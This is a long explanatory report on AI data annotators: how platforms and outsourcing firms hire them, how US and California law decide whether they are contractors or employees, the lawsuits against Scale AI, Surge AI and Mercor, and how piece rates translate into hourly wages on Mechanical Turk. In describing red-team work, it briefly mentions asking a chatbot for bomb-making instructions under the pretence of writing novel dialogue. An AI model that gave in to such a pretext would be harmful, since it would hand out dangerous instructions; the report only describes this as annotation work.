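# Contractor status for AI data annotators: pay, working conditions and the quality of safety labels

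## Who labels AI training data, and how they are hired

Data annotators label, rate, write or correct the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. Most AI models learn from examples, and many examples are of little use until a person has marked what they contain or judged how good they are. Most annotators find work through online platforms, which mostly hire them as independent contractors. The law treats independent contractors as running a business, so minimum-wage, overtime and injury-insurance rules do not cover them.

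Some of their labels are used to make chatbots safer, so their terms of work matter beyond their effect on the annotators themselves. Contractor status could lower pay, low pay could lead to hurried judgments, and the resulting errors could end up in a model's safety training, but each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### What annotators do

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's international development agency, describes the work as a cycle. Workers collect and clean text, images, audio and video, then annotate it. After a model has trained on this data, they check its output. The cycle starts again when the model's performance drifts or the model is used in an unfamiliar setting.

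The tasks vary considerably in how much judgment they require. Image labelling is the simplest. An annotator draws a rectangle, known as a bounding box, around each cyclist in a street photograph, so that a vision model can learn to recognise cyclists. Two careful people will draw nearly the same box. A preference comparison requires more judgment. The annotator reads two chatbot answers to the same request, say for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and picks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train the model towards the kind of answer people picked. In a harm rating, the annotator reads a single answer, perhaps a reply to someone who wants to lose weight dangerously fast, and scores how much harm it could cause. In a red-team attempt, the annotator tries to get the model to produce harmful output, for example by asking for bomb-making instructions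 under the pretence of writing dialogue for a novel, and records whether it does. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) classes red teaming as ordinary data work, a form of output checking.

A safety-relevant label is a human judgment that developers use to make a model less harmful or to test whether it is. Harm ratings and red-team findings always qualify. A preference comparison qualifies when the annotator has to weigh harm, as in choosing between a refusal and a helpful answer to a question about bombs, but not when the choice is only about usefulness, as with two letters to a landlord. The term excludes boxes drawn around cyclists in images used to train self-driving cars, although mistakes in them could endanger people crossing the road.

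One developer may buy all three kinds of text judgment. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document the data behind their models, quotes Anthropic as saying that workers for Claude 3 selected preferred outputs, evaluated outputs against a range of criteria, and did adversarial testing for safety vulnerabilities. Anthropic uses "several data work platforms" to engage and manage these workers.

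### Three ways of hiring

On an open marketplace, anyone with an approved account can pick up tasks posted by businesses and researchers, known as requesters. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the best-known example until it closed in September 2026. Requesters set the pay, and Amazon charged a fee on top, according to its *Pricing* page. Requesters also checked the work, and Amazon's *FAQs* for workers stated that Amazon did not decide whether or when to approve it. A requester could stop offering tasks to a worker, but only Amazon could deactivate the worker's account. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) is a partisan opinion article by a former full-time MTurk worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon. It gives a first-hand account of faulty algorithms that suspended accounts and security checks that could ban people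 for sharing an internet address with a family member.

Contractor platforms recruit annotators and assign them to clients' projects. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI, which runs the platforms Remotasks and Outlier, are examples. The client buys labels from the platform and need not post a price to any worker. According to GIZ, specialised platforms of this kind require workers to complete training modules before they can take the better tasks, pay somewhat more than general marketplaces, and keep unilateral control over payment and task allocation. They also score workers' performance by methods the workers cannot see. Silva notes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, that such platforms pay per task, and only if the client evaluates the work positively. The platform can end the work by deactivating a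 worker's account or assigning no tasks to it.

Scale AI gives a more favourable account, telling SOMO that Remotasks contributors "are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work", and that its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. GIZ's description and Scale AI's conflict less than they appear to, at least on hours, because annotators choose when to log in but the platform controls whether any work is available.

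An outsourcing firm employs annotators on its own payroll, usually in an office, and sells their work to AI developers. GIZ gives Sama, in Kenya and Uganda, and CloudFactory, in Nepal, as examples. The firm sets wages, limited by what its clients will pay. Team leaders, quality auditors and client-facing supervisors check the work, and software times each item. GIZ reports that firms often demand 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. The firm can dismiss an annotator or let a short contract lapse. In Kenya, according to GIZ, some employers set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits.

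Companies do not always fit neatly into these groups. Silva lists Appen as an outsourcing firm, GIZ lists it as a platform, and Appen calls its workers "contributors". Appen's history also shows how much power a client can hold under any of these arrangements. In 2023, US workers on a Google project at Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. The next year, Google ended the contract, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google cited efficiency, and Silva does not establish that the pay rise was the cause. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, but the number of contractors who lost work is unknown.

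Some arrangements don't fit any of the three groups. Microsoft has run its own crowdsourcing system, UHRS, for years and staffs it with workers from outside vendors. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot that offers labelling tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities.

Annotators with employee status can still be poorly paid, and outsourced workers can be employees rather than contractors. GIZ compares two groups who did similar work on ChatGPT. Contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour, while Sama's employees in Kenya earned under $2. In this case, the country affected pay far more than the form of contract did.

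Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) report that workers enter the field through both microtask platforms and outsourcing firms, but do not say which is more common. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) says most work on the platforms as independent "work providers", and *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* also calls formal employee status uncommon. These claims rest on researchers' knowledge of the field, not on a census. A census would be difficult partly because developers do not always disclose their suppliers. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. From public sources, Silva found at least 30 intermediaries supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 that supply Amazon, and considers the list incomplete.

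### One MTurk task, from posting to payment

MTurk's rules are useful to examine in detail because Amazon published them and much of the research on annotators' pay and conditions comes from the platform. For example, a requester might offer five people 10 cents each to rate the same chatbot answer for harm.

The requester first described the task, which Amazon called a Human Intelligence Task (HIT), by filling in a form or sending the equivalent through software. The Amazon Web Services guide *HIT attributes* lists the settings: a title, a description, keywords, the reward, the time allowed for each attempt, how long the task would stay on offer, how many workers could do it, and any qualifications they needed. The requester also set an auto-approval delay, which was the time they had to review an answer before the system approved it automatically.

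Workers with the right qualifications then saw the task in a list. When a worker accepted it, a timer started. If the limit was 300 seconds, a worker who had not finished by then lost the task, and it became available again. Workers could also return an unfinished task without harming their rating, but they were not paid for the time they had spent on it. AWS's *Retrieving HIT status* gives the example of a task with places for five workers. Three workers accept it, leaving two places open. The remaining places fill, but one worker backs out and a place reopens. The task is ready for review once five answers are in.

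Amazon gave the requester up to 30 days to approve or reject each answer. According to AWS's *ApproveAssignment*, approving an answer paid the worker the reward and Amazon its fee, and the approval failed if the requester's account was short of funds. The basic fee was 20 per cent of the reward, so five ratings at 10 cents each cost the requester 60 cents, of which the workers received 50. Amazon charged a further 20 per cent for tasks open to ten or more workers, so ten ratings at the same price cost $1.40.

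Workers were not paid for rejected work. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only from people who were plainly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for an honest mistake or for misreading unclear instructions. This was only advice, and the worker FAQ listed a wrong answer as a permissible ground for rejection. A worker who disagreed could write to the requester, who might not read the message but could reverse the decision within 30 days of submission. The FAQ mentioned no appeal to Amazon. Under its terms, every submitted answer belonged to the requester, with no exception for rejected ones. Workers often worried less about losing 10 cents than about their approval rate, which counted towards the Masters qualification and its access to tasks reserved for the workers Amazon rated highest. AWS itself observed that most workers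 "zealously guard their approval rating".

Approved earnings went into a balance, which workers could choose to receive every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days. New workers waited at least ten days for their first payment. Workers in the United States could choose between a bank transfer and an Amazon gift card, but many workers elsewhere could receive only the gift card.

### The rise and closure of MTurk

MTurk grew out of a system Amazon had developed to divide its own low-skill, hard-to-automate work among many people at once. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, decided to sell the method to other companies, and the marketplace opened in 2005. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Early tasks included transcribing audio and captioning images.

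Machine-learning researchers, like businesses, found MTurk useful because it could put a small question to thousands of people cheaply. The Allen Institute for AI used it to build datasets that teach models common sense, and Anthropic recruited MTurk workers for its early preference data. In 2018 Amazon began to market the workforce as a source of training data for SageMaker, its service for building machine-learning models. By then competitors were emerging. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that MTurk had been in decline as Amazon invested less in it and other platforms gained ground, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories turned to vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which offered vetted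 experts for harder judgments.

In mid-2026 Amazon posted a banner saying that MTurk would take no new customers from 30 July and that "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." On 25 August news broke that the service would close on 30 September. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw the new banner at first, and that most of the workers Kauffman came across heard the news from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email on 27 August, 34 days before the closure.

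Amazon said that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* found no fuller explanation. Journalists have pointed to AI taking over simple tasks, and to a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46 per cent of the MTurk workers used AI models to do the work. Either may have influenced the decision, but Amazon has not said so. It named no replacement service.

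Under Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject work already submitted, after which the system approved whatever remained. Workers originally had until the same date to verify their payment details, but on 12 November Amazon extended that deadline to 30 November.

### How many people do this work

Nobody has counted data annotators. GIZ refers to "millions" of workers behind AI systems but gives no method for the figure. Amazon long advertised in its product documentation that MTurk had more than 500,000 workers across 190 countries, but it did not say how many were active.

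The most widely circulated figures cover all online gig workers, a much broader group than data annotators. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million. The lower figure is based on registration numbers for about 60 per cent of online gig platforms, with web traffic used to predict the rest. The total was then divided by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker registers. The upper figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries, which had 956 gig workers among its 7,015 respondents. The sociologist Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, points out that this total covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks, so it includes designers and programmers who have never labelled anything. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* nevertheless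 gives the range as a count of "data laborers", which overstates their number by a wide and unknown margin.

Registration is a poor guide to activity. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated in 2021 that there were 163 million registered accounts but that only 14 million people had ever worked through one, figures the World Bank cites. If that is roughly right, platform annotators in 2021 numbered well below 14 million, since they were only one part of the gig workforce. Employees of outsourcing firms would add to the total. It is therefore plausible that millions of people have done some annotation, but the number who do it regularly or live on it is unknown. Market size is no firmer a basis for an estimate, because forecasts differ widely. One puts the industry at $17.1 billion a year by 2030, and another puts it at $10.2 billion by 2034.

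GIZ, drawing on earlier studies, describes data annotators as mostly aged 20 to 35, often with university degrees, and concentrated in countries such as India, the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela. In richer countries the work more often supplements another income, though Kauffman, who took it up after a serious illness, says the workforce also included single parents, carers and disabled people who needed to earn from home.

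*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and what expertise they had, but often left out their pay, training and language proficiency. A language model extracted these details from the papers. Its agreement with a human-checked sample was only moderate (0.606, where 1 is perfect agreement), but human coders agreed with one another no better.

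## How the law decides whether an annotator is a contractor

Workers who registered on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) accepted its *Participation Agreement*, the standard contract for workers and requesters, which said they performed tasks "as an independent contractor and not as an employee" of the requester or of Amazon. That clause would not have decided their status in court, because American judges also look at how people actually work. A company misclassifies a worker if it treats them as a contractor when the law counts them as an employee, even if the worker agreed to the label.

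### What MTurk workers signed

Amazon described MTurk as a "venue" where requesters and workers dealt with each other. Under the Agreement, Amazon was not a party to their transactions, had no control over the pay or the quality, safety or legality of the tasks, and did not resolve disputes or guarantee that requesters would pay.

Requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but the Agreement didn't define "good cause". Amazon stayed out of disputes, so requesters decided for themselves whether they owed payment. They owned even the answers they rejected, because each was a "work made for hire", a copyright term for work that belongs from the start to whoever ordered it.

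Workers also agreed that they could not claim workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical costs and lost wages after an injury at work. They had no right to the holiday pay, sick leave or health insurance that Amazon or a requester might give its employees. They were responsible for their own taxes and for obeying any legal limits on working hours.

Some other clauses are hard to reconcile with the idea that each worker was running a business. Workers had to perform tasks personally and could not let anyone else use their account, so they could not hire help. They could not substitute software for their own judgment. A worker who found a good requester on MTurk could not do that requester's tasks anywhere else without Amazon's permission.

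Amazon could close an account immediately and for any reason, and a worker who broke the rules could lose the remaining balance. Workers had to take complaints against Amazon to small claims court or to arbitration, a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge. They gave up the right to bring a class action, in which many people with small claims sue together. Amazon also capped its liability, as far as the law allowed, at the fees it had earned from that worker's tasks over the previous twelve months. For someone who earned $5,000 in a year at the basic 20 per cent fee, the cap would have been $1,000. Amazon reimbursed arbitration fees on claims under $10,000 unless the arbitrator found them frivolous, but a lawyer would have had little reason to take a single case of that size.

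### What a contractor gives up

Most American employment rights belong only to employees. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a rule that the department proposed in February, summarises the main federal ones. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by lawyers who represent annotators against Scale AI and Surge AI, lists what California adds. An employee generally has these rights, and a contractor does not:

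- at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, and overtime pay for hours beyond 40 in a week, under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (FLSA)
- an employer who must keep records of hours and pay
- unpaid leave for serious family or medical reasons, with a job to return to and continued group health cover, for those who meet the eligibility rules
- workers' compensation, unemployment insurance and an employer who pays part of the payroll taxes
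- federal protection for forming a union and bargaining collectively
- in California, meal and rest breaks, wages paid on time and repayment of business expenses.

Being paid by the task does not by itself make anyone a contractor. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that the FLSA can cover employees on piece rates. An employer may pay 10 cents a label, but if a week's pay comes to less than the minimum wage for the hours worked, the employer must make up the difference. The employer's duty to keep records matters for annotators because, without records, often only the worker knows how long the unpaid parts of the job took.

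The US Fair Labor Standards Act does not cover work done in foreign countries, so it does not protect annotators working in Kenya or the Philippines. Amazon Mechanical Turk's Agreement required workers from outside the United States to do all their work abroad, which put that work outside the Act too.

### California's ABC test

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. Under section 2775 of the state's Labor Code, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor must prove three things, which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, sets out:

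- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same nature as the work.

The worker is an employee unless the company proves all three conditions. A bookshop that calls in a plumber can prove them, since the plumber decides how to fix the leak, the shop doesn't sell plumbing, and the plumber has other customers.

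Companies that sell labelled data will struggle to meet condition B. Even if Scale AI stopped monitoring its annotators and let them set their own prices, it would still have to show that labelling data is outside its usual business. The main way to avoid condition B is to qualify for an exemption. California excludes some professions and some contracts between businesses from the ABC test, and courts then apply *Borello*, an older and more flexible test that weighs many facts about the relationship.

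### The federal economic reality test

Under the FLSA, to employ someone includes "to suffer or permit to work", a deliberately broad phrase that the Act does not explain. In the 1940s the Supreme Court began to decide who was an employee by looking at "economic reality", meaning whether people depended on a business for work or were in business for themselves. In one 1947 case it found that men who unloaded coal were employees, because they could gain or lose only through their own labor and simple tools. It found that truck drivers in the same case, who owned their trucks and hired their own helpers, were contractors.

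*Goldberg v. Whitaker House* (1961) is closer to annotation. The workers made goods at home for an organisation that argued they were not its employees. The Court disagreed because they made what the organisation wanted and took the pay it set, whereas self-employed people would have sold their products for whatever price they could get. An annotator who labels at home for pay set by a platform could claim to be an employee on much the same grounds.

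Courts weigh several factors, and successive administrations have disagreed about how. A 2021 rule gave extra weight to two "core factors", control over the work and the opportunity for profit or loss. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) replaced it with an analysis that did not rank the factors in advance. One of the department's objections to the 2021 rule was that it prohibited any consideration of whether the work was central to the employer's business.

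On 19 November 2026 the Department of Labor announced the final version of its February proposal, which rescinds the 2024 rule and restores an analysis "substantially similar" to that of 2021. The new rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Michael Best.

The analysis in the February proposal starts with who controls the work. Workers look like contractors if they set their own schedule, choose their projects and are free to work for competitors, and like employees if the company controls their schedule or workload. Agreed deadlines and quality standards like those businesses normally impose on each other do not count as control.

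The next factor is the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. A contractor can earn more, or lose money, through initiative or investment, for example by hiring a helper or buying better equipment. Someone who can earn more only by working longer or faster looks like an employee.

If both core factors favor the same classification, it is very likely the correct one. If they conflict, three lesser factors may matter more: whether the work needs skills that the company does not teach, whether the relationship is continuous or sporadic, and whether the work is part of an integrated production process. Actual practice counts for more than theoretical rights, so a right to negotiate prices carries little weight if the worker can only accept or decline the price on the screen.

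How much annotators earn, and whether they live on that money or have other income, does not settle whether they are employees or contractors.

The rule is the department's interpretation of the FLSA. It will guide federal inspectors, but judges can reach their own conclusions. An employer that relied on the rule may have a defence even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The rule does not preempt state law or change anyone's status for federal income tax. An annotator in Los Angeles could therefore be an employee under California law and a contractor under the FLSA for the same hour of work, and the company would owe the California minimum wage.

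### Three annotators under both tests

Three hypothetical workers rate chatbot answers for harm. The first picks up tasks from many requesters on MTurk, as workers could until September. The second works on a timed project at Outlier, under conditions that workers have alleged in court: software takes screenshots, pay drops when a task runs over its time limit, and Scale decides which project comes next. The third is a toxicologist who consults for several drug companies and spends a few evenings a week rating answers about poisons for a contractor platform. The platform pays a fixed hourly rate, and the project is due to last two months.

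The table gives a reading of how each part of the two tests would apply. No court has ruled on these facts.

| Part of the test | MTurk worker | Outlier worker | Toxicologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC: free from control | disputed | employee | contractor |
| ABC: outside the company's usual business | depends who the employer is | employee | employee |
| ABC: own business of the same kind | employee | employee | disputed |
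| Federal core factor: control | contractor | disputed | contractor |
| Federal core factor: profit or loss | employee | employee | employee |
| Federal: skill | employee | employee | contractor |
| Federal: permanence | depends who the employer is | disputed | contractor |
| Federal: integrated production | disputed | employee | disputed |

All three would probably be employees in California, because failing one condition is enough. Few MTurk workers ran labelling businesses of their own, so anyone who counted as their employer would have failed condition C. The toxicologist does run a business, but that does not help the platform meet condition B, which concerns the platform's own business. Unless an exemption applied, the platform would have to treat the toxicologist as an employee for those evenings.

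The results under federal law are less uniform, and the Outlier worker has the best case for employee status. Scale could argue that contributors choose their own hours and that its time limits and monitoring are ordinary deadlines and quality checks. The department's proposal gives that argument some support, because one of its examples is a truck driver who faces penalties for late deliveries and is still a contractor. But the driver has agreed to the deadlines and has substantial control over how the work is done, while Outlier workers allege that Scale sets the limits and moves them to worse-paid projects without notice. They also cannot earn more through business decisions. Lou Pechman, a New York employment lawyer quoted in *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*, calls the ABC test "a pretty low bar" for showing that someone is an employee, but thinks the alleged facts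 would be enough under any standard.

The toxicologist would more likely be a contractor under federal law, because they work elsewhere, can turn projects down, brought their own expertise and will leave in two months. Their consulting income from drug companies matters little to how the rating work is classified. The proposal gives a similar example of a woman who repairs houses for a construction company at a fixed hourly rate and makes a large profit from a food truck at weekends. The food truck is a separate business, so its profits do not make her a contractor in construction. The case for contractor status would be even stronger if the toxicologist quoted a price for the whole project and hired a junior colleague to do part of it.

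The MTurk worker falls in between. Workers chose their hours and tasks, which points to contractor status. But the Agreement banned helpers and automated judgment, which removed two of the usual ways to profit through investment and so points toward employee status. Workers could still show some initiative by learning which requesters paid well, which counts somewhat the other way. The proposal also gives the example of a freelance journalist who works from home and submits articles that the newspaper may accept or reject. The journalist's work is separate from the rest of the newspaper's production, which points to contractor status, and a requester would say the same of a submitted label. A worker could reply that a label has value only once the requester combines it with thousands of others, which seems closer to assembly-line work than to writing a newspaper article.

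The two tests differ mainly in how much it matters that the company sells annotation. In California, that fact alone can make an annotator an employee. It matters little under the new federal rule's approach, because the department's proposal distinguishes work that is part of an integrated production process from work that is important to the business.

### Who would have employed an MTurk worker

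On Outlier, one group of companies recruits annotators, assigns their projects, pays them and sells the result. On MTurk, the requester set the price and judged the work, while Amazon handled the payments and controlled access to the marketplace. Amazon and the requester could each reasonably argue that the other was the employer.

Amazon's best argument was the venue clause. If MTurk only introduced buyers to sellers, Amazon had no more reason to pay workers wages than a market hall's owner has to pay stallholders. But Amazon also took a percentage of every payment, reserved the right to rate workers, and gave those it rated highest access to better tasks. Under the ABC test, a court would also have had to decide whether Amazon's usual business was running a website or supplying human labour.

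A requester could argue that it had bought a few minutes of work from a stranger, but the strength of that argument would have depended on the requester's usual business. Labelling was probably a side activity for a museum that paid people to transcribe old letters. An AI developer that collected preference comparisons to train its chatbot would have found it harder to claim that the work was outside its usual business.

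Who counts as the employer affects how much a worker could recover. Suppose someone spent 50 hours in a week on tasks for 30 requesters and another ten hours searching for tasks. If Amazon was the employer, the worker could claim the minimum wage for all 60 hours and overtime for 20 of them. If each requester was a separate employer, each owed wages only for its own tasks, and none owed wages for the ten hours of searching. No overtime was due either, because the worker did not come near 40 hours for any one requester. A court can treat two companies as joint employers, which might let the worker recover some of this pay, but the worker would first have to show that both had enough of an employer's role.

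Workers can still bring claims over MTurk tasks even though the platform has closed. Clarkson gives California's time limit as three years for most wage claims and up to four for claims of unfair business practices, so claims over the last tasks could be filed as late as 2029 or 2030. A worker suing Amazon would have to overcome the arbitration clause. To sue a requester, a worker would have to find out who it is, and may have only an account name to go on.

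### What has happened in court

The earliest well-known American case concerned CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that later became part of Appen. CrowdFlower broke clients' projects into small tasks and sent them to workers through MTurk and other sites. In *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, which began in federal court in 2012, Christopher Otey claimed that the company owed its workers the minimum wage. CrowdFlower maintained that they were contractors, and the parties settled before the court decided the question. Otey avoided some of the difficulty of MTurk's structure by suing CrowdFlower, which had organised the work, and not Amazon.

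In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, along with the staffing firm HireArt and Scale executives including Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, McKinney alleged that Scale attracted workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when projects ran past a time limit. He also alleged that workers were not paid for compulsory training or project preparation, and had no control over their assignments, rates or deadlines. Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, by McKinney's lawyers, adds that workers who complained were more likely to lose their position.

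Scale disputed the claims and later agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. King & Siegel report that the parties reached the settlement through mediation and that the San Francisco court has given it preliminary approval. This means a judge has found the terms reasonable enough to present to the people they cover, who can object before the judge makes a final decision. The settlement covers people who lived in California while they worked as contributors for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

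The complaint estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 workers in California were affected. If that is about right, the fund comes to between $625 and $1,250 per worker before lawyers' fees and costs. The number of workers could be higher, since the settlement also covers more than a year of work after McKinney sued. At the start of the case, reports put the potential damages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and even $200 million would be 16 times the settlement. King & Siegel take Scale's willingness to pay as a sign that such companies find the ABC test hard to pass. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and workers accept less than they claimed for the same reasons. The settlement does not make Scale's annotators employees, and it covers only people who lived in California.

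Clarkson brought a similar suit against Surge AI in California in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Surge deliberately misclassified annotators and received a "major windfall in labor costs" as a result. The annotators worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. The plaintiffs also seek pay for training time and repayment of business expenses.

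*White v. Mercor*, filed in federal court in northern Texas on 8 May 2026, concerns the largest number of workers. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports an allegation that Mercor, to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, misclassified more than 30,000 people who trained models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The figure comes from the plaintiff, and no court has tested it. The docket lists the case under "other statutory actions" rather than the separate category for FLSA suits, so it may not depend on the economic reality test.

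Scale has faced further suits, including one by Outlier workers over the psychological effects of disturbing prompts. The Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale, HireArt and the freelancing site Upwork for possible FLSA violations since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the department dropped the investigation on 9 May 2025, while the Trump administration was loosening enforcement on contract work. That decision does not mean the department found that Scale had obeyed the law.

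These cases are not known to have produced an American ruling on whether annotators are employees. *Otey* and *McKinney* settled before a court decided the question. Such rulings are rare partly because agreements like MTurk's send disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions do not bind courts in other cases.

In December 2020, before the EU's platform work directive and the International Labour Organization's Convention 193, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a crowdworker was an employee of the platform that gave him tasks. He had completed 2,978 tasks in eleven months, checking how shops and petrol stations displayed branded products. His contract did not oblige him to accept any tasks, but the platform's rating system let workers at higher levels take several at once and complete them on a single route, which raised their hourly earnings. The judges held that this system had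 induced him to do the work himself, continuously and under detailed instructions. However, they also found that the platform had since validly dismissed him, and they sent his claim for pay back to a lower court.

MTurk's approval ratings and Masters qualification gave workers a similar reason to keep working, so the German court's reasoning could apply to some annotators. It would fit Outlier better than MTurk, because the German platform contracted directly with the worker. The ruling has no authority in American courts, and the worker in that case was checking shelves in person, not labelling data.

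Disputes over unpaid time would continue even if a ruling clearly made annotators employees. On the day the Department of Labor dropped its investigation, Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale in New York, sued the company and HireArt. Agape had started as a contractor in November 2023, become a full-time hourly employee the following March and moved to a salary in June, doing similar work throughout. The complaint alleges that Scale's software did not count time spent in meetings and on calls, that pay stopped when a task passed its allotted time, and that managers discouraged staff from recording overtime. Scale replied that it works hard to pay contributors fairly and would "vigorously defend" itself. If the allegations are true, Scale left some of Agape's hours unpaid even after she became an employee, though her new status gave her a stronger legal claim to those wages.

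## How piece rates and unpaid time become an hourly wage

MTurk paid by the task, so its workers had no hourly wage until somebody calculated one. The usual measure is the effective hourly wage, meaning the money a worker receives divided by all the time they spend working. With a fixed piece rate, the formula is:

effective hourly wage = (accepted tasks × piece rate) ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

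Unpaid time is working time that earns nothing. It includes searching for tasks, taking qualifying tests, training, and doing work that the worker abandons or the requester rejects. Researchers disagree widely about what MTurk workers earned per hour, mostly because they count different activities as working time.

### From 10 cents a task to $3.26 an hour

Suppose a requester offers 10 cents to rate a chatbot answer, and each rating takes a minute. A worker who did nothing but rate answers would finish 60 an hour and earn $6. If the worker spends a third of each hour searching for tasks and taking tests, only 40 minutes are left for rating, and the hourly wage falls to $4. If the requester also rejects 5 per cent of the ratings, the worker is paid for 38 of the 40 and earns $3.80.

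The losses multiply, so the hourly wage is $6 × 2/3 × 0.95 = $3.80. The requester, who sees only how long each rating takes, could honestly believe the job pays $6 an hour.

An American contractor also owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, once net earnings from self-employment reach $400 a year. The rate is 15.3 per cent, charged on 92.35 per cent of net earnings, so the tax on $3.80 is about 54 cents, which leaves $3.26. An employee pays only 7.65 per cent, because the employer pays the other half. Contractors can deduct half of the tax from their taxable income, but this helps only those who earn enough to owe income tax.

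### What MTurk's logs recorded

The most detailed evidence on MTurk pay comes from Crowd Workers, a browser plugin that workers could choose to install. It estimated the hourly value of tasks and logged when workers accepted, submitted or returned each one. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed the plugin's records from September 2014 to January 2017. The data covered 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks, most of them from late 2015 to the end of 2016. Workers' median hourly wage was $1.77 and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, about 4 per cent, averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

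Even with timestamps, working time was hard to define. Workers often accepted several tasks at once, to stop other people taking them, and then did them one by one. Hara and colleagues therefore counted time in three ways:

- Adding up the time from accepting each task to submitting or returning it gave the $1.77 median. A task waiting in a worker's queue counts as work under this method, even while the worker is busy with another.
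- Merging overlapping tasks, so that each minute counted once, raised the median to $2.11.
- Merging overlaps and also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks, when workers were probably searching or waiting for a page to load, gave $1.99.

The choice of method hardly changes the median wage, but it greatly changes the estimates of how much time workers lost and to what. By the first method, workers spent 143,981 hours on tasks, including 45,778 hours (32 per cent) on tasks they returned without pay. Hara and colleagues concluded that returned tasks lowered wages more than anything else. But when they merged the overlaps, total working time fell to 98,427 hours, so nearly a third of the first total was time counted more than once. Half of the returned tasks took under 29 seconds, but the mean was more than six minutes, which suggests that some stayed open for a long time while the worker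 did something else. The true loss from returned tasks was probably well below 45,778 hours.

Search time, by contrast, is undercounted. The count included only gaps of a minute or less between tasks, which came to 4,603 hours, under 5 per cent of the total. Any longer gap was treated as the end of a working session. Someone who searched for 20 minutes and found no decent task would appear not to have worked at all.

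Workers lost little time directly to rejection. Requesters rejected 0.6 per cent of the roughly one million tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, compared with 5 per cent in the invented example. Hara and colleagues point out that workers may have returned doubtful tasks to protect their approval rates. If so, some of the time lost to avoiding rejection appears in the data as returned work. The logs do not record why workers returned tasks, and broken forms or bad instructions could also have been the reason.

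### Other estimates of unpaid time

Other researchers have estimated that between a quarter and a third of total time is unpaid. Toxtli, Suri and Savage built their own browser plugin to measure it. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports that they found MTurk workers spent nearly a third of their time on "invisible tasks".

*Digital Labour Platforms* (Berg 2018) draws on surveys of workers for the International Labour Organization (ILO). The 2017 survey had 2,350 usable responses from workers on MTurk and four other platforms. Gizmodo reports that workers earned an average of $4.43 an hour for paid time and $3.31 once unpaid time was included. The second figure is about a quarter lower, which implies that about a quarter of working time was unpaid.

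VoxEU's account of the same survey says that workers spent 20 minutes "every hour" on unpaid work, which suggests a third of their time. The two accounts are consistent if the 20 minutes came on top of each paid hour, since 20 minutes out of 80 is a quarter. Other uses of the figure could be ambiguous in the same way. In the invented example, using a quarter instead of a third would raise the wage after rejections from $3.80 to $4.28.

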